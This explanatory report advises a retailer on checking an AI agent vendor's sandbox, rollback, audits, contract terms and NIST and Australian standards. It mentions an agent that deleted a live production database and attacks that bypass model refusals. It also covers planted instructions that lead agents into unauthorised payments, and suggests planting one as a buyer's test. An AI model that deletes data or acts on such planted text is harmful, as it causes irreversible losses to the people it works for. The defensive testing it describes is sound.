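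Updates to the sandbox itself are easy to overlook, but a buyer can't assume that test results from an earlier version still hold. Two fixes to Claude Code, for example, made its sandbox stricter. Before version 2.1.284, the network proxy would connect to whatever address an allowed name led to, including services on the developer's own machine. Before version 2.1.285, a downloaded project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after a developer had turned them off in their own settings. The default write permissions in the documentation have also changed. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists the project folder as the only place where commands can write by default, while the current edition adds a temporary folder.

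The marker and address tests are simple enough for a script to request each time the agent starts. If either attempt succeeds, the harness should not give the agent any work. Repeating the tests also catches unannounced changes, such as an employee adding a folder to the sandbox to get a build working.

### What a small buyer can check without engineers

A shop with four employees can't put a relay in front of its payment service. It can still do a useful share of these tests in an afternoon, using the product's settings pages, a second email account and a few dollars:

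- **Reach:** open the list of connected apps in the shop's email, payment and accounting services, and remove everything the agent doesn't need. Then ask the agent for something it shouldn't be able to see, such as last month's bank statement, and check the service's activity log if it has one.
- **Refund limits:** buy a cheap item from the shop, request a refund, then request it again. Set the cap below the price of another test order and ask for that money back. A limit in the payment service counts for more than one written in the agent's instructions.
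- **Planted instructions:** write from the second account that a manager has already approved an exception. The agent should pass the request to a person.
- **Halt:** start a few test requests, press the off switch and time how long it takes for emails and refunds to stop. Then disconnect the agent in the payment service itself and confirm that it can no longer read or pay anything.
- **Recovery:** delete a test customer record and try to get it back. Export the shop's records every week to an account that the agent can't access, and open the file now and then to see that it is complete.

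The shop should also set a spending limit with its AI provider, if the provider offers one, and keep only a modest balance in the account the agent uses to pay refunds. These steps don't require the shop to understand how the agent works, and they will still limit losses if every other precaution fails.

GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists a few precautions, including validating outside tools before use and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The list is for cyber defence agents, but those two precautions suit a small shop equally well.

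The shop can't see how the vendor isolates one customer from another, what happens if the sandbox fails to start, or whether a delayed confirmation leads to a second payment. It can ask the vendor to demonstrate the last two on a video call with a test account, which is better than a written assurance, though the vendor will choose a setup that works. If the vendor won't demonstrate them, the shop can let the agent draft refunds and have an employee issue them. With 20 refund requests a week, that takes perhaps half an hour, which is worth it to avoid a risk the shop can't measure.

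## What vendors' documents, contracts and official standards can establish

A buyer has to rely on documents to learn how long a vendor keeps backups, which of its employees can read customers' orders, and what it will pay after an accident, because the buyer can't test these things. Supporters of written assurance argue that one auditor can examine a vendor for thousands of customers, few of whom could do the work themselves, and that a written promise gives the buyer something to enforce. Sceptics reply that such documents seldom cover the parts of an agent that fail, and they have the better evidence about sandboxes and undo.

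### Five grades of evidence

Suppose a vendor promises on its website that its refund agent runs in a "secure sandbox". The table lists the evidence the retailer could rely on, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | The vendor wants buyers to believe it | Which tools the sandbox covers, and what it blocks |
| Product documentation | How the vendor intends the feature to work | Whether it is on in the retailer's account |
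| Inspected configuration | The setting is on today | Whether the limit works, and who can switch it off |
| Independent audit report | An auditor examined certain controls for a stated date or period | Everything outside that scope and period |
| Test in the buyer's environment | The limit held against those attempts | Other attempts, and the vendor's internal systems |

This order suits limits that the retailer can test itself, but not the vendor's internal practices, such as how it controls its employees' access to data. For those practices, an audit report is probably the best evidence a buyer will get.

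The retailer should also separate statements about limits from statements about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's response to a US government request for comments on agent security describes approval workflows, configurable tool permissions, and models built to pause before high-impact actions. A buyer can inspect the permissions and approval settings, but the pause is only a tendency of the model. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the responses, reports that some respondents rejected a model's refusal as a control because adaptive attacks had bypassed such defences more than 90% of the time.

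### What an audit report covers

Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The vendor's management writes the description of the system that the auditor examines, so the vendor largely chooses the scope.

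If a vendor's audit report covers 2025 and the vendor launched its refund agent in March 2026, the report may contain no evidence about the agent. Even a report that includes the agent may test only whether former employees lose their access, whether engineers review code changes, and whether the vendor backs up its database nightly. The vendor could pass all these tests and its agent could still run commands outside its sandbox or pay a refund twice. Database backups protect the vendor's records but have no bearing on whether anyone can recover a mistaken $400 refund from a customer.

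Reports may also exclude the vendor's suppliers, which for an agent can include the cloud host and the company that provides the model. Many reports list controls that the customer must operate, such as limiting what an access key permits. The retailer can save time by asking the vendor which numbered control in the report covers the agent's sandbox and which covers recovery from its actions. If the vendor can't identify a control for one of these, the audit didn't cover it.

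*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents that work on their customer records. HubSpot lists compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Breeze was also one of four products in the index that could act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. It may well have an off switch, but a buyer couldn't tell from the certificates.

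Audits also go out of date. A report on last year's controls is a weak guide to a product whose model may change several times a year. In June, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security (NIST, 2026).

### What developers disclose about sandboxes and safety tests

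Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They recorded what each developer had published and sent the results to the companies for correction.

- They found documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for 9 of the 30 agents.
- Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25.
- There was no information about third-party testing for 23, and the researchers could document such testing for only three.
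- Four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than only on the underlying model.
- Of 240 entries about safety across all the agents, 135 were empty.

By contrast, only five of the agents had no documented compliance standard. Certificates are common, and published tests of the agent are rare.

The gaps were largest in the products that a company like the retailer would be most likely to buy. For business workflow agents, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Seven of the 13 business products had documented safeguards that customers could set up themselves, but no documented sandbox.

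These figures measure what vendors disclose, not how safe their agents are. The researchers didn't test the agents, and a vendor may have a good sandbox that it describes only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments from a developer, so some blanks may be mistakes. Some may also have been filled since.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers published ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The two indexes used different criteria for including agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their counts support the first point well, and a buyer that wants to know about a sandbox will usually have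 to ask the vendor. It is harder to say whether a legal requirement would produce useful reports or just more paperwork.

### Replit's recovery terms

Readers can still learn a lot from documentation if they read it closely. Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in 2025, now publishes detailed instructions for recovering data. It offers three kinds of recovery, which restore different things.

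Replit's checkpoint rollback returns the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier state. It does not change the production database, which holds the live data. A buyer who read only that Replit's agent "has rollback" could easily miss this limit.

**Point-in-time recovery** restores the production database to its state at any second within a set window. It is on by default, with a seven-day window. Customers can turn it off or shorten the window to six hours, and those on more expensive plans can extend the window to 28 days.

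Replit's scheduled backups save a full copy of the production database once a day, near midnight. Replit archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips these backups while it is archived.

Suppose the retailer's order system ran on Replit and the agent damaged it at 3 pm. If staff used point-in-time recovery at 4 pm to restore the live database to just before the damage, it would also lose the 100 or so orders that had arrived since. Replit warns that after a restore, a customer can go back to an earlier point "but not forward".

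When a customer restores a scheduled backup, Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to get it back. An employee who restores the wrong backup at night therefore has to wait for support to respond. Exporting the current orders before either kind of restore would be wise.

| Question | Replit's answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can restore? | For a personal app, the owner and collaborators who can edit it; for a workspace app, editors, publishers and owners | Whether the agent can start a restore or shorten the history |
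| How far back? | Seven days by default, up to 28 on some plans | How to recover from a fault found later |
| How much work is lost? | Everything after the chosen moment | How to merge later orders back in |
| How long does it take? | Connected apps may see "a brief interruption" | The total time for a large database |
| What if the restore was a mistake? | Support can return the data that a backup replaced | How soon support will act, and how long the data survives |

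Replit also lets customers view old data without changing the live database, which helps them choose the right moment to restore to. But if somebody has replaced the database credentials, as a company should when an agent has misused or leaked them, history from before the change may not be viewable. It is unclear from the documentation whether a restore would still work in that case, so this is a good question to ask before an accident.

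The seven-day window would cover a deletion that staff notice the same afternoon, but not a slow fault that the retailer finds when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. Even 28 days could be too short, since an error on the 1st would be 30 days old on the 31st.

A vendor can also change its documentation without the customer's agreement, so if the retailer depends on a particular window or response time, it should put that in the contract.

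### Contract terms that matter for an agent

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends service level agreements with failure thresholds, tracking of changes to models and prompts, and an exportable record of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. It doesn't supply contract wording. The terms below illustrate what the retailer might request.

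| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, safety filter or tool description |
| Version pinning | The right to stay on a tested version for six months after the next one appears |
| Backup retention | 45 days, in storage that the agent's credentials can't change |
| Recovery point and time | At most five minutes of lost data, with service back within two hours of a request |
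| Starting a restore | Either of two named employees at any hour, and never the agent |
| Logs | Every tool call, its result, the time and the model that answered, exportable for a year |
| Incident notice | Within 24 hours, for any effect outside the agreed permissions |
| Irreversible harm | The vendor pays for losses caused by the parts it controls, up to a stated sum |

A requirement to give notice of changes needs an exception for emergencies, because a vendor that finds a security hole shouldn't wait 30 days to fix it. The vendor could fix it immediately and tell the retailer the same day. Version pinning also has a limit, because no clause could have prevented the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

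The contract should define when the promised recovery time starts. At PocketOS, the restore took under 30 minutes, but the outage lasted more than a day. If a vendor promises recovery within two hours of a support engineer opening the ticket, a failure over a weekend could cause a similarly long outage.

Incident notice is the contract term most likely to fail because of its wording. In an October 2026 document, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a "control incident", in which an agent causes the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target. An agent that makes unauthorised payments with a valid key could cause the first without the second. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft similarly argued to NIST that existing US definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the retailer's contract promises notice only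 of "security incidents", the vendor might not have to report the payments.

Copying the new definition into the contract wouldn't fix this. The definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and NIST, NSA and CISA count a planted instruction as an instruction. It would therefore exclude a payment that a customer tricked the agent into making, and probably also a double refund caused by a late confirmation. The retailer would do better to define an incident by its effect, such as any payment, message, deletion or disclosure beyond the agreed permissions, whatever the cause. It could also ask to hear about near misses, which the three agencies define separately.

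Compensation for irreversible harm is usually the hardest contract term to get. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over some period, often a year. If the retailer pays $1,000 a month, a one-year cap would be $12,000. An agent that emptied the $250,000 payment account could then leave the retailer with a loss of $238,000, even if the vendor admitted fault. Knowing the cap therefore helps the retailer decide which permissions to give the agent.

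The parties may also disagree about who caused the loss. Staufer and colleagues observe that a platform and its customer build a business agent together, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. In the refund example, the cause might lie with the model's provider, the harness, the payment service or the retailer's own instructions. Without its own copy of the logs, the retailer would have to rely on the vendor's records to argue its case.

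A four-person shop can't negotiate most of this and will get the vendor's standard terms. It can still use the table to compare vendors, and give the agent less access where the terms don't cover something.

### What the Australian Government requires of its agencies

Governments have begun to publish standards for agents that a buyer might cite instead of writing its own. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the federal government on technology. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026, lists the following under the heading "Agencies must":

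- **Shutdown:** set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, and connect the switches to operational controls.
- **Rollback:** design fail-safes "such as automatic rollbacks", redundant checks and alerts, and make sure that somebody can audit them.
- **Irreversible actions:** provide a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.
- **Decommissioning:** shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools and logs.

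The requirements are worded as mandatory but loosely defined. DTA gives rollback as an example of a fail-safe, so an agency could arguably meet the criterion with checks and alerts instead. Agencies set their own minimum for kill switches, which might be two minutes or two hours. DTA describes rollback as a way to restore "the last known safe state", which may mean restoring the system without reversing any payments it made.

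An agency decommissioning an AI agent should copy the records it must keep before it clears anything. In *Statement 41* of the underlying standard, DTA tells agencies to preserve compliance records for future audits, while the addendum calls for them to remove or reuse an agent's logs. DTA's *Statement 40* also calls for an analysis of how the shutdown will affect the agency's operations. When the retailer retires an agent, it could sensibly copy the records it must keep, analyse the effect on its operations, and cancel the agent's keys.

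The addendum is for Australian Government agencies. DTA calls it best-practice guidance but also says that agencies using agents are "expected to apply" it, so it is stronger than advice but weaker than a rule. It doesn't bind the retailer, even in Sydney, or its vendor. A vendor that sells to federal agencies may have to meet similar terms in its contracts, and other customers could then ask for the same features.

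### What NIST has asked and published

In the United States, NIST is developing guidance on AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026, asked how far organisations had got in using "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions. NIST included that question in a short list for respondents without time to answer everything. It also asked what documentation model developers should give to companies that build on their models.

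More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments. The Technology Policy Institute lists narrow permissions, rules enforced outside the model, and monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks rather than create a new one. Trade associations wanted any guidance to remain voluntary.

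NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that AI agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents also asked the government for guidance on implementation. The document summarizes their views and does not set a standard.

NIST's later documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". A document about "SI agents" is therefore not necessarily limited to extraordinarily capable systems.

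NIST, NSA and CISA give the most practical advice in their October document. They recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an allowlist where possible, and building a way to stop them quickly. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The agencies add that some of the practices may also suit organisations that only deploy such agents.

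NIST is still developing more detailed controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt its catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. When NIST updated the page on 20 October, it had a detailed outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts but doesn't act on them. A week later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions.

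NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's incident-response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, the retailer's contract has to specify who does what after an accident.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it addresses |
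|---|---|---|
| Australian addendum | Mandatory wording in best-practice guidance | Federal agencies |
| New South Wales guidance | Advice, expressly optional | State agencies |
| The six agencies' guidance from May | Advice | Organisations that adopt agents |
| October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary advice | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents |
| NIST's classification of attacks on agents and defences | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |
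| NIST's controls for single and multiple agents | Planned | Organisations that use agents |

None of these documents legally requires a private retailer to sandbox an agent or reverse its mistakes, although privacy and other laws may still apply. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence procurement standards and regulators' expectations.

A buyer can make such advice binding on its vendor by writing it into the contract. The clause should name the document, its date and the practice, because a promise to "follow NIST guidance" would leave both sides arguing about which guidance they meant. It should also add the figure that the document lacks. For example, the retailer could cite the October practice on stopping agents and require all payments to stop within two minutes of an order to halt.
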